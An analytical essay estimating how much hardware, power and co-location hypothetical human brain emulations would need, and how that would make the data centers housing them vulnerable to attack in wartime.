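# The military vulnerability of brain emulations housed in data centers

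## What brain emulations are and why their location matters in war

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its workings closely enough to behave as the brain's owner would. To make one, researchers would scan a brain in very fine detail, work out how each cell responds to signals, and run the resulting model on computers. The emulation would start with the owner's memories, skills and temperament. Many people call the procedure mind uploading. The economist Robin Hanson calls emulations "ems" in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about what a society of them might look like.

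Nobody has emulated a human brain, but people can study now what would happen to emulations in a war, because much of the answer depends on buildings, power lines and missiles, which already exist. Emulations run on computers, and large numbers of computers are housed in data centers at fixed locations. A state that assigned its weapons research to emulations might gain a very fast workforce, but it would have to house them in places an enemy could locate.

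### How an emulation differs from a trained AI system

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, starts as random numbers. Training software shows it text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. With enough of one person's writing, such a system can imitate that person rather well, but nothing inside it corresponds to the person's neurons. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, the physician Maximilian Schons (2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches outward behavior, from an emulation, which recreates the internal architecture that produces the behavior.

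The numbers in an emulation must therefore come from brain tissue. Neuroscientists need a wiring diagram of the brain (a connectome) and recordings of activity in living neurons. Schons's minimum standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation includes a verified diagram of every neuron, connections that grow and wither as they do in life, chemical messengers such as dopamine, timing accurate to the millisecond, and a virtual body for the brain to control.

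An employer of emulations would thus be hiring a known person. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to scan first, stresses this because the first emulation would have the original person's values and character flaws. The paper also predicts perfect memory and inevitable superintelligence, but these do not follow from the definition, since a faithful emulation of a forgetful engineer would also be forgetful. Hanson assumes that people will understand brains too poorly to make more than limited tweaks to them, so in his scenario the power of emulations comes from copying and speed rather than from better minds.

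### Copying and speed

An emulation is data, so anyone with that data and spare hardware can start a second one, which shares the first one's past but has its own experiences from then on. An emulation's mind state is the stored data that fixes its memories and character at one moment, and from which an operator can restart it. In his *Book Review* of Hanson's book, Scott Alexander gives the example of a company with a thousand openings for programmers, which could find one very good programmer and copy her a thousand times. Copying also lowers training costs, because one emulation learns the job and every later copy already knows it. A weapons laboratory usually runs short of first-rate specialists before it runs short of office space, and copying removes that limit as long as there is hardware to run the copies.

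Speed takes a little arithmetic. The speedup of an emulation is the number of times faster than a living brain it runs, and its subjective time, the time it experiences, is

subjective time = calendar time × speedup.

An emulation running at ten times human speed lives ten days in one calendar day. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson takes as typical for his scenario, it does almost three years of thinking in a day. He expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, over a very wide range. The same hardware could then run a thousand copies at human speed or a single emulation a thousand times faster, and either way they would do a thousand person-years of work per calendar year.

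A thousand copies of an emulation can test a thousand variants of a design at once, while one fast emulation can follow a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. For this reason, Hanson's scenario has managers and programmers running fast. Neither approach shortens a physical experiment, such as a test of metal fatigue. Hanson also denies that speed by itself would do much for economic growth. He attributes the fast growth of his emulation economy mostly to competition, the importance of computers and, above all, factories that could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines. The military case for speed is therefore stronger for research, planning and software than for industrial output in general.

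The military literature on emulations is thin. *Uploading Brain into Computer* says only that a military use is easy to imagine. Writing on AI is more detailed, and some of it applies to emulations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats AI far beyond human ability more as a way to speed up all military innovation than as a single new weapon. In the worst case for its rivals, one state would gain what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly" on power, and the paper expects that some leaders who saw this coming might take preventive action. A building full of fast human minds would be less capable than a superintelligence, but a rival that watched a laboratory do decades of weapons research in a year would have much the same reason to stop it and would know roughly where to strike.

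### Where the technology stands

Brain emulation has so far progressed only to the worm and, in part, the fly. According to Schons, by late 2025 scientists had finished complete wiring diagrams for nine worms and two fruit flies. The best-known fly model covers more than 127,000 neurons, and its builders validated it against the circuits real flies use for feeding and grooming. The simulated worm, with about 300 neurons, still does not crawl properly. Nobody has a whole-brain model of a mouse, which has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece of rodent brain anyone has imaged in the necessary detail is about a cubic millimeter. A team led by Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, using an MRI scan of Feng as a guide to how densely they connect. Such a scan is much too coarse to show individual connections, so the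 model tested scale and did not copy Feng's brain. It needed 14,012 graphics processors and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, about 120 times slower than real time.

Recording the brain may be the hardest part. On current trends, Schons expects that recording a whole mouse brain neuron by neuron is decades away, and that doing the same for a human brain would take centuries, if it is possible at all. He hopes software could instead infer a neuron's activity from its structure, but calls the idea unproven. Hanson guessed that emulations would arrive within about a century. A human emulation in the 2040s would be early by either estimate.

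Many people now expect AI to arrive before brain emulations. Hanson's scenario assumed the opposite order, with other forms of AI less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, which would leave a long period of high demand for emulated labor. That assumption now looks much less plausible, since Schons wrote in 2025 that language models had surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks. If AI systems do most research before the first emulation runs, emulations may never be the workforce that decides a war. The physical problem changes less, because an air defense officer has the same job whether the building houses emulations or other AI, so evidence from AI data centers applies to both.

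### Hanson's cities and the first objections

In Hanson's scenario, many billions of emulations live on Earth, most of them copies of about a thousand unusually productive people. Wages fall close to the cost of hardware, the economy doubles every few weeks, and ordinary humans live on their investments at the margins of this economy. Nearly all emulations crowd into a few dense, hot cities, mainly because fast-running minds notice the delay when talking to distant colleagues. Cooling pipes fill about half the volume of these cities and may bring in slush and carry away water near the boiling point.

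Some details in his economic account also bear on how well such a place would withstand attack. Builders put up the cities quickly from modular units, which link into a lattice to resist the wind. The buildings don't last as long as today's and withstand earthquakes less well, which fits his view that capital becomes less durable in an economy growing so fast. He also lists cities that are not dense enough among this world's likely market failures.

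Hanson writes in his summary of the chapter on conflict that poverty among emulations suggests more war, while their greater subjective age suggests less. Big cities suggest "fewer small wars, but more big wars." He adds that emulations need not fear death but would fear the destruction war brings. In a sentence from the book that Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*, Hanson says that wars today, like cities, are spread evenly across all possible sizes. This may help explain his point about big and small wars. Presumably, once most of the population lives in a handful of city-states, few small parties are left to fight small wars.

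Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, considered whether emulations would look after the planet better than humans do in *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* (Scientific American, 2016). He wrote that they might, since fast minds might solve problems such as climate change and nuclear weapons before these got out of hand. But he warned that a population living in a few giant cities would be extremely vulnerable in war, and that a few big bombs could wipe all of it out. He thought this new danger might outweigh the benefit, and called the calculus "murky". Baum is concerned with the survival of a civilization. He discusses the danger in only a few sentences and does not address whether copies kept elsewhere would survive the bombs.

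Alexander describes the same danger in a joke about pensions in the *Book Review*. He imagines an emulation that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved $10. It can retire at a thousandth of normal speed, which costs ten cents a year, and live forever on one percent interest. But other minds are meanwhile living through a week every second, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Sooner or later, he writes, a big war will break out, somebody will bomb Amazon's data centers, and the retiree will die after a couple of subjective minutes.

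The joke's arithmetic is correct. Two minutes for the retiree are about 33 hours on the calendar, and in that time a mind that lives a week per second lives some 2,300 years, long enough for a war to start. Hanson makes the same point when he writes that instability in the wider civilization limits how long a slow retiree can expect to live. For a given yearly chance of attack, an emulation's risk per subjective year is inversely proportional to its speedup. At a speedup of 1,000, a one percent yearly chance of losing the data center means one expected loss per 100,000 subjective years. Fast emulations could therefore feel quite safe in a building that a defense ministry would consider badly exposed, because the ministry has to plan for missile attacks in calendar time.

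### The argument in five premises

Baum and Alexander each assume several things, some of which can be true without the others. In the argument below, which concerns a state at war, an emulation workforce means all the running emulations that one state or company employs.

1. The workforce depends on large facilities.
2. These facilities must be few and close together.
3. An opponent can disable them.
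4. Recovery is slow.
5. Therefore an opponent can cancel the advantage of speed.

This requires less damage than Baum's bombs would do. The attacker only has to stop the work for long enough, and does not have to kill anyone, emulated or otherwise. The outage is the time during which an attacked site cannot run emulations, whatever the cause. How long it must last depends on the attacked state's lead, which is the number of months before a rival has an emulation workforce of its own. A ten-day outage would matter little to a state with a two-year lead, while a one-year outage could more than use up a six-month lead. So even if the first four premises are true, the fifth follows only when the outage is long enough compared with the lead.

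Hanson himself gives a reason to doubt that emulations would depend on large facilities. He describes computing hardware, still hypothetical at this scale, that would use much less energy than a human brain running at the same speed. Feng's experiment suggests that they would need such facilities, because it used a whole supercomputer to run one slow, crude model. Estimates of what a real emulation would need vary very widely.

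Hanson is the main source for the claim that emulations must be housed at a few sites close together, but his reasoning applies fully only to very fast emulations. A state that accepted a lower speedup could spread its emulations over a wider area, so anyone who thinks a modest speedup is enough to win will reject this premise.

Baum and Alexander assume without discussion that an opponent can disable the sites. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers it plausible that states will target the data centers that train and run military AI systems, and cites the lists of airfields and missile silos that both sides kept in the Cold War. Besides bombing, it lists attacks through space systems, computer networks and supply chains, and propaganda that feeds local anger at data centers and at the power and water projects that serve them. Since the 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf, the dispute has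 been over how much damage such attacks do and how far defenses can limit it.

The claim that recovery is slow is weakest in Hanson's scenario. His emulations can save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, builders work fast, and an economy that doubles in weeks could replace even heavy losses quickly if enough of it survived. The first state to own an emulation workforce would probably have the backups but not yet that economy, so it would have to wait for chips and transformers from ordinary factories.

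*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a rival that expects to be overtaken may act before the emulations make their discoveries. This weakens one objection to the conclusion, that an attack would come too late to matter because it could not undo discoveries already shared outside the data center. A second objection draws on Hanson, who thinks that speed alone adds little to growth. If the same were true of military research, an attacker would have less of an advantage to cancel.

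## How much hardware and electricity one emulation needs

The first premise, that an emulation workforce depends on large facilities, holds only if each emulation needs a great deal of hardware. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) calls the requirement "radically uncertain" and cites the field's 2008 roadmap, in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second for one human brain. One modern AI chip can reach the bottom of that range, but all the world's chips combined fall far short of the top. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows whether a faithful emulation has to track only the electrical signals between neurons or also the chemistry inside each cell, and each extra layer of detail multiplies the computation required.

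### Counting the operations

To get workable numbers, Zanichelli and colleagues describe two simplified models. In the simpler one, a neuron adds up incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five sections, tracks the currents through the membrane of each, and lets synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another) grow briefly stronger or weaker with use. A very detailed model could need hundreds of sections per neuron, so even the second model doesn't set an upper limit. Both models also omit chemical messengers, so neither would meet Schons's own minimum standard.

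The cost of the detailed model is a matter of multiplication. A human brain has, on a common estimate, 170 trillion synapses. The program moves the brain forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so one second takes 10,000 steps, and updating a synapse takes about eight operations per step:

170 trillion synapses × 10,000 steps × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

The neurons add only about 2 percent. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) round the total to 10¹⁹ in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their report.

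Analysts often measure AI hardware in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on this kind of work, so the detailed model would need about 209,000 of them. The chip is about 15 times faster at the dense matrix arithmetic used in AI systems, but a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular to benefit. Memory traffic raises the requirement further, because the chips would have to read every synapse 10,000 times a second. Moving that much data would take the memory bandwidth of about nine million H100s, or perhaps 400,000 to a million if the programmers reused data cleverly.

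Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9 percent of the updates nothing has happened at the synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating in one step how much its state has decayed since the last signal. Each such update takes about 100 operations instead of eight, but at one signal a second it replaces 80,000 operations, a reduction by a factor of 800.

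The saving for the whole brain is much smaller, about 44 times in theory, because each neuron's electrical state changes continuously and the program still has to compute it at every step. On real hardware the gain might be 10 to 50 times, since each signal goes out to synapses scattered over thousands of chips. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect event-driven programs to save a few orders of magnitude. They add that the advantage shrinks in densely connected networks that fire often, and that most software for graphics chips still lacks the necessary functions.

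### Why memory sets the size

With event-driven updating and lower numerical precision, about 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic, but the emulation would not fit in their memory. A signal can reach any synapse at any moment, so the chips have to keep the current state of every synapse, even idle ones, in fast memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model would need 12,500 to 37,500 chips.

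But their two reference models cannot form new memories, because they leave out the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning. An emulated engineer who forgot yesterday's test results would be of little use to a weapons laboratory. Adding learning roughly doubles the data held for each synapse, bringing the total to between 3 and 5 petabytes, depending on numerical precision. Holding that much data would take about 40,000 to 60,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

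Lower estimates, of 20,000 or even 10,000 chips, also require deleting the weakest synapses, about 40 to 70 percent of the stored data, on the theory that they contribute little. Nobody has tested this in a realistic brain model. The arithmetic below uses a range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as the central figure, and is therefore somewhat optimistic. The range is also rough, because an AI model did much of the underlying calculation and nobody has measured how event-driven programs perform on this many chips.

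Existing machines suggest the range is not absurd. The processors that ran Feng's model at Fudan had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or about 0.22 petabytes in all. The model fitted because it had only 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the number assumed above, and stored very little about each. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has more than 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so it could just about hold one emulation that learns. They put the typical price of a machine in this class at $600 million.

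### From chips to megawatts

An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but it also needs a server, a network and cooling. To estimate a cluster's peak demand, the research group Epoch AI multiplies the chip rating by 1.82 for the other computing equipment, then by a further factor for cooling and losses. If the second factor is 1.2 to 1.4, each H100 accounts for 1.5 to 1.8 kilowatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, and the most modern sites use closer to 1.0 or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At an intermediate value of 1.4 kilowatts, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation draw 28 megawatts, so a site with a total supply of one gigawatt can run about 36 emulations.

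| Chips per emulation | Power | Emulations on a one-gigawatt site | Cost per hour at $2 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 71 | $20,000 |
| 20,000 | 28 MW | 36 | $40,000 |
| 40,000 | 56 MW | 18 | $80,000 |

A living brain runs on about 20 watts, so the emulation in the middle row uses 1.4 million times as much power as the person it copies. It also costs some 200 times as much per hour as a senior professional at $200. Running it faster would narrow these gaps somewhat. Because the number of chips is set by memory needs, much of their arithmetic capacity sits idle at human speed, and the same 20,000 chips might run the emulation up to about five times faster before the need to synchronize them limits the speed. A gigawatt would then support some 180 person-years of work per calendar year, the output of a medium-sized research institute.

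The hardware for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. If emulations arrived while hardware was this expensive, a defense ministry would presumably reserve them for the few jobs for which it trusted only one particular person.

### What the largest sites could hold

Sites of this size exist. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November 2026 was the campus Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site about 824. Cooling and losses add 20 to 40 percent to these figures. About one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

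Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the summer of 2026, enough for 55 emulations if each needs 20,000. Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, with about 130,000, could hold six. These counts are rough because H100-equivalents measure computing power, and an emulation runs out of memory first.

The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, enough to run 185 emulations. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI was tracking in mid-2026 had a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, and could run about 730 emulations if they did nothing else. By one forecast, the world's AI chips will total 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. They could run 2,000 emulations, or 20 if one percent of them were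 used for emulations.

On these numbers, a state that wanted a hundred emulations would need 2.8 gigawatts, as much power as two or three of the largest existing data center campuses. It could not easily hide sites that large. Epoch AI finds and measures them using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. A foreign intelligence service can use the same methods and others.

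One emulation needs 20,000 chips because of its memory requirements, but these don't require two emulations to share a building. The state could, in principle, place its hundred emulations in a hundred buildings of 28 megawatts each, and Epoch AI says that data centers below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Much of the world's hardware is already outside the giant campuses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025.

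If an emulation needs a lot of hardware and electricity, that demand could be partly divided among several buildings. I still expect the first owner to use a few big sites, because hardware on this scale is easiest to find where somebody has already connected it to power and cooling. Spreading it across many small sites would take an early decision by someone already worried about attack.

### Carlsmith's much lower figure

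A well-known estimate appears to imply that emulations would not need large data centers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 percent. An H100 reaches about 10¹⁵ on the dense arithmetic that AI systems use. At that rate, each mind would need one chip, and a gigawatt site would hold about 700,000 of them. The standard Nvidia rack in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* holds 72 chips and takes up about half a square meter of floor, so a workforce of a hundred would fit in two racks.

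Carlsmith, however, was estimating the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks. By a task he means a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and writing code that solves it. He explicitly leaves out continuity with a particular person's identity, and he does not require the computer to work the way a brain does. He compares this to asking how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the job of an old one, whereas emulating a brain is like reproducing the old bridge beam by beam.

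He also assumes that the computer has as much memory as it needs, and notes that the number of operations is often not the limit in brain modeling. One of his examples is the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who did not have the 10 petabytes he needed to store the strengths of all the synapses in a brain simulation, so he had the program regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. That can work for an invented brain whose wiring follows from a rule, but no short rule would regenerate a real person's wiring, because it has been shaped by a lifetime of chance events.

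Carlsmith's number may still matter later. Once an emulation runs, engineers could train an ordinary neural network to imitate it (a procedure called distillation), and the imitation might need far less computing power than the original. In Schons's terms, the result would be a simulation. Whatever it was called, a weapons laboratory would need it to still think like the original specialist after six months on a project. That is doubtful, because the next few seconds of someone's behavior are much easier to copy than the way their memories and opinions develop over a year.

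### If computing power is plentiful when emulation arrives

All the figures so far use the hardware of 2026, and no human emulation will run on that. The relevant price of computing is the price when scientists can scan a brain and understand the scan. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with a randomly drawn level of biological detail, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, a future price curve for computing, and dates at which scanning and neuroscience would be ready. Emulation arrived once the necessary computing was affordable and both scanning and neuroscience were ready. In half of the scenarios where it arrived at all, it did so before 2064.

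Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. When computing comes last, the first emulation is necessarily expensive, at between one million and one billion dollars. Needing a supercomputer like El Capitan for each emulation would put the cost near the top of that range. When neuroscience or scanning comes last, computers have had years to get cheaper, and a million dollars may buy thousands of emulations at the start. In the most extreme scenarios it buys many billions, though Sandberg himself doubts how seriously to take those.

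His energy estimates split the same way. In most scenarios, emulations use far more power than a living brain, in some cases more than the world's electricity production in 2010. When breakthroughs in neuroscience come late, emulations need very little power.

The percentages are weak evidence. Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, and when he switched to another data set on the history of computing prices, the share of scenarios in which computing came last fell from 56 to 32 percent. The order in which the technologies arrive matters more than the exact percentages, and more recent work favors cheap emulations. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short overview, identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better brain models. Meanwhile, AI companies are buying chips at a pace that no emulation project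 could have paid for. If collecting the data takes until the 2040s or much longer, enough hardware will probably already exist by then.

Memory is the main reason for caution, because it improves slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years and memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold. If the amount of brain data a watt can support also grew 1.6-fold every two years, it would be 110 times higher after 20 years. One emulation would then need about 250 kilowatts instead of 28 megawatts, and a hundred would need 25 megawatts, less than one needs at 2026 rates. Hardware designed for brain simulation could reach that efficiency sooner. Intel's Hala Point system at Sandia National Laboratories, whose chips update synapses only when signals arrive, can already hold 128 billion synapses. However, matching the number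 of synapses in a human brain would take over 1,300 such systems, and Hala Point's simulated neurons are simple.

If each emulation needed far less hardware and electricity, a state in an arms race would probably keep its large sites and run more emulations in them. A gigawatt campus might then house 4,000 instead of 36. Destroying that campus would still be a serious loss, but a hundred of the best emulated researchers could carry on in any ordinary data center with 25 megawatts to spare, provided that copies of them had survived elsewhere.

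## Why faster emulations must be closer together

An emulation needs a large computer for its memory and electricity, but this doesn't require two emulations to be in the same town. The second premise, that the facilities must be few and close together, therefore depends on communication delay. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. People on the phone within one country don't notice the delay, but an emulation at a speedup of 1,000 would, because each hundredth of a second would feel like ten seconds.

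Communication delay limits how far apart the chips running a single emulation can be, since they have to pass nerve signals to each other. It also limits how far apart two emulations can be if they want to talk. At any given speedup, the maximum distance between the chips is about 500 times shorter than the maximum distance between two emulations in conversation.

### The chips of one emulation

The hardware estimates are based on a detailed brain model that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. In the simplest arrangement, each chip computes what its neurons do in one step, sends their signals to the other chips, and waits for the other chips' signals before starting the next step. At normal speed, light in fiber covers 20 km in one step. At a speedup of 5, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, during which light covers 4 km. The chips also have to compute in that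 time, so the actual distance limits are shorter.

On present hardware, computing is the tighter constraint, and it limits the speedup to about five. If 20,000 H100 chips share the brain's 86 billion neurons, each chip has 4.3 million. A neuron takes about 345 operations per step, and an H100 working at reduced precision does about 130 trillion a second, so the arithmetic for one step takes about 11 microseconds. At a speedup of 5, a step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for sending signals and updating synapses. At a speedup of 10, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone.

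An owner willing to pay for 40,000 chips could halve the arithmetic and perhaps reach 10, with 4 microseconds per step to spare. More chips stop helping well before 100, where a step lasts one microsecond. On the Chinese supercomputer LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop through the network, according to Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, a paper on simulating a whole brain. (This is Guangnan Feng of Sun Yat-sen University, not the Feng of the Fudan experiment.)

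These limits assume that every chip must exchange data with every other chip at every step, but distant parts of a brain can exchange data less often because nerve fibers are slow. *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, 2026) cites a measured speed of about 3.5 meters per second between visual areas of the macaque brain. Such areas can lie several centimeters apart, so a signal between them can take several milliseconds to arrive, and a computer has the same amount of simulated time to deliver it. Only connections between nearby neurons, with delays as short as 0.1 milliseconds, require an exchange at every step.

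Simulators usually waste this slack. To keep the workload even, they assign neurons to the machines in turn, so every machine ends up with close neighbors of neurons on every other machine. Lober and colleagues instead put each brain area on its own machine. The machines then had to exchange signals only once per simulated millisecond instead of ten times. In a test with 128 areas on 128 machines, the time spent moving data fell by 76 percent and the total running time by about 30 percent.

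Much of the gain came from less waiting. Under the old scheme, the other machines waited at every step for the slowest one to finish. If a machine's slow steps came at random, they would partly average out over ten steps, and the waiting time should fall by a factor of √10, or 68 percent. It fell by 48 percent because slow machines tended to stay slow for thousands of steps. An older survey of simulation software, *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, gives a simpler demonstration on two processors. One network ran 7.3 times slower than real time when its shortest nerve delay was 0.125 milliseconds, but only 1.3 times slower when that delay was one millisecond.

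The Sun Yat-sen group's CerebroSim software, which ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 18,432 computers, exploits the slack in two other ways. The average nerve delay in its model is 76 steps, though the shortest is a single step. CerebroSim sends the urgent signals first, then uses idle network capacity to send signals that are not due until later. This raised performance by 59 to 262 percent compared with standard communication routines.

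Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, tested a second program on a marmoset brain model with 9.7 million neurons. In this program, the machines keep computing without waiting for late signals. When a signal arrives late, the software returns the affected neuron to its state at the time the signal was due, recalculates from there, and sends cancellations for any signals the neuron should not have fired. All the machines stop to synchronize only every 20 steps, or two simulated milliseconds. Longer intervals brought no further gain, because the program had to redo too much work. Even with this method, simulating 1.5 seconds of brain activity took 13 seconds.

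If the parts of an emulation exchanged signals once per simulated millisecond, the distance limits would grow tenfold, to 200 km at normal speed and 40 km at a speedup of 5. If the chips stopped computing while waiting for signals, the 40 km limit would fall to about 18 km. The amount of data is manageable. At one signal per neuron per second and five bytes to identify the sender, a whole brain at normal speed sends about 3.4 terabits a second, roughly what two of LineShine's 22,680 computers can handle. But these experiments all ran on single supercomputers, and most of the models ran slower than real time, so the idea that an emulation could be spread over neighboring towns is an extrapolation.

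Splitting an emulation between two sites would also be a poor defense. Each half of the brain is useless without the other, so an attacker could stop the emulation by destroying either site or cutting the cable between them. An owner worried about missiles would do better to keep each emulation in one building and put other emulations elsewhere. The limit on distance applies only to the chips running a single emulation, so it doesn't restrict how far apart different emulations can be.

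### Emulations that talk to each other

Suppose two emulations running at the same speedup are a distance *d* apart. A question and its answer together cover that distance twice, which takes 2*d*/*v* seconds on the calendar if signals travel at speed *v*. The emulations experience this wait multiplied by their speedup. If they will tolerate a subjective delay of 0.1 seconds, the greatest distance between them is

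*d* = *v* × 0.1 / (2 × speedup).

With *v* at 200,000 km a second, this comes to 10,000 km divided by the speedup.

| Speedup | Greatest distance for a conversation | Subjective wait for a reply from 10,000 km away | Distance light covers in one 0.1 ms step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 km | 0.1 seconds | 20 km |
| 5 | 2,000 km | 0.5 seconds | 4 km |
| 10 | 1,000 km | 1 second | 2 km |
| 100 | 100 km | 10 seconds | 200 m |
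| 1,000 | 10 km | 100 seconds | 20 m |
| 10,000 | 1 km | 17 minutes | 2 m |

Hanson reaches nearly the same result. He says that emulations meet well in virtual reality when the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time, and that at a speedup of 1,000 they need to be within 15 km of each other, which is the distance the formula gives for light in a vacuum. The tolerance of 0.1 seconds is a rule of thumb, and the distances grow in proportion to it. Colleagues who accept a delay of half a second, as people once did on satellite calls, could be five times farther apart.

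The table also assumes a direct cable. Bruce Maggs and his team found that small amounts of data often take 37 to 100 times longer to cross the public internet than light would need (Duke Today, *web surfing feels instantaneous*, 2022). They attribute much of the delay to how networks route traffic. At a speedup of 5, this delay would shrink the 2,000 km to about 30 to 80 km. A defense ministry that could afford emulations could presumably afford its own fiber, but it would have to lay or lease the lines before dispersing the emulations.

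If every emulation has to be able to talk to every other, the faster they run, the less space the state has in which to scatter their buildings. The area falls with the square of the speedup, so running ten times faster leaves a hundredth of the space. At a speedup of 10, the whole workforce has to fit in a circle 1,000 km across, which has about the area of Turkey. At 100, the circle covers some 7,900 square kilometers, a little less than Crete. At 1,000, it covers 79 square kilometers, so an attacker would have to target an area only the size of a town.

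Running emulations more slowly so that they can be farther apart need not reduce the total amount of work, since the state can run more copies for the same money. But work that one mind has to do in sequence takes longer. A problem that needs a subjective year of continuous thought takes under four days at a speedup of 100 and more than five weeks at 10. The importance of this delay depends on the research, but it would matter to a state with a short lead.

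Emulations that run at different speeds gain little from being close together. Suppose a manager running at 1,000 times human speed asks a question of an engineer 1,000 km away who runs at 10 times human speed. If the engineer thinks for five subjective seconds before answering, half a second of real time passes, which the manager experiences as more than eight minutes. The signal's travel time adds ten seconds to the manager's wait. Only fast emulations that talk to other fast emulations have a strong reason to share a site.

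### Hanson's case for dense cities

Hanson expects most emulations to do office work in city centers and to meet often. His blog post *Em City By Combo Auction* is about how such a city could divide up its space. In it, the computers running the emulations stay in place during meetings and only exchange signals, which puts "a huge premium" on fast, dense hardware in the center. Emulations with physical bodies work farther out, in mining, manufacturing and transport. Cooling changes from air at the edge to water nearer the center and perhaps molten salt at the core.

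A city of tightly packed computers produces heat in proportion to its volume, but the surface through which coolant enters and leaves grows more slowly. Hanson (2013) argues in *A Future Of Pipes* that pipes that split into ever smaller branches can still bring coolant close to every point inside. With a good design, the share of the city's volume that the pipes occupy grows only with the logarithm of the total volume, so each doubling of the city's volume adds the same small amount to that share. He also notes that economists often model the value a city produces as growing faster than its size, in which case a bigger city can easily pay for the extra pipes.

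His estimate that pipes would fill about half the city comes from a separate calculation. He assumes future chips that waste less energy per operation the slower they switch. If a processor costs *p* to own, and *q* times the square of its switching speed *g* to power and cool, then

cost per unit of computing = *p*/*g* + *q* × *g*.

The total cost is lowest when hardware costs as much as energy and cooling combined, so the owner spends half the budget on each. Hanson expects power supplies to be compact but cooling to be bulky, so he estimates that pipes will take up roughly half the volume.

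The plumbing argument shows that a very large city could stay cool, but not why anyone would build one. The share of space taken by pipes rises slowly with size, so several smaller sites would be slightly easier to cool. Hanson favors density because it lets emulations meet without delay, and for whatever else makes big cities productive. Meeting without delay matters most at the speedups he considers typical, around 1,000, which is far above the ceiling of about five on present hardware.

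In the same post on city planning, he expects emulations to be sped up until doubling their speed again would much more than double the computing cost. On 2026 hardware, that point comes at around five times human speed. By his rule, the first emulations would therefore run slowly enough to converse across 2,000 km.

### Work that can wait for an answer

Even very fast emulations do not need to talk all the time. Much research consists of writing and reading, and a colleague who sends a draft for comment doesn't expect an immediate answer. A signal takes about 200 milliseconds of calendar time to reach the far side of the Earth and return, which is a little over three subjective minutes at a speedup of 1,000. That delay would ruin a conversation but would bother few people in email.

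*Henson On Ems*, Hanson's response to a writer who worried that the speed of light would slow down very large minds, gives historical support for this reply. Hanson argues that the distance over which people can talk without delay has had little effect on the size of cities and cultures. Cultures held together when messages took weeks, and many separate cultures survive now that almost anyone can phone anyone. He thinks the size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. He does expect fast emulations to have some unit of organization about as large as the distance over which they can talk easily, with important dealings continuing beyond it.

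This weakens his case for a single dense city more than he seems to allow. If commuting set the size of human cities, and emulations mostly send signals instead of traveling, one of the main historical reasons for packing people together does not apply to them. Being close would still save time, and buyers might pay well for that, but a ministry that feared bombs could decide to spread emulations out and accept the delays.

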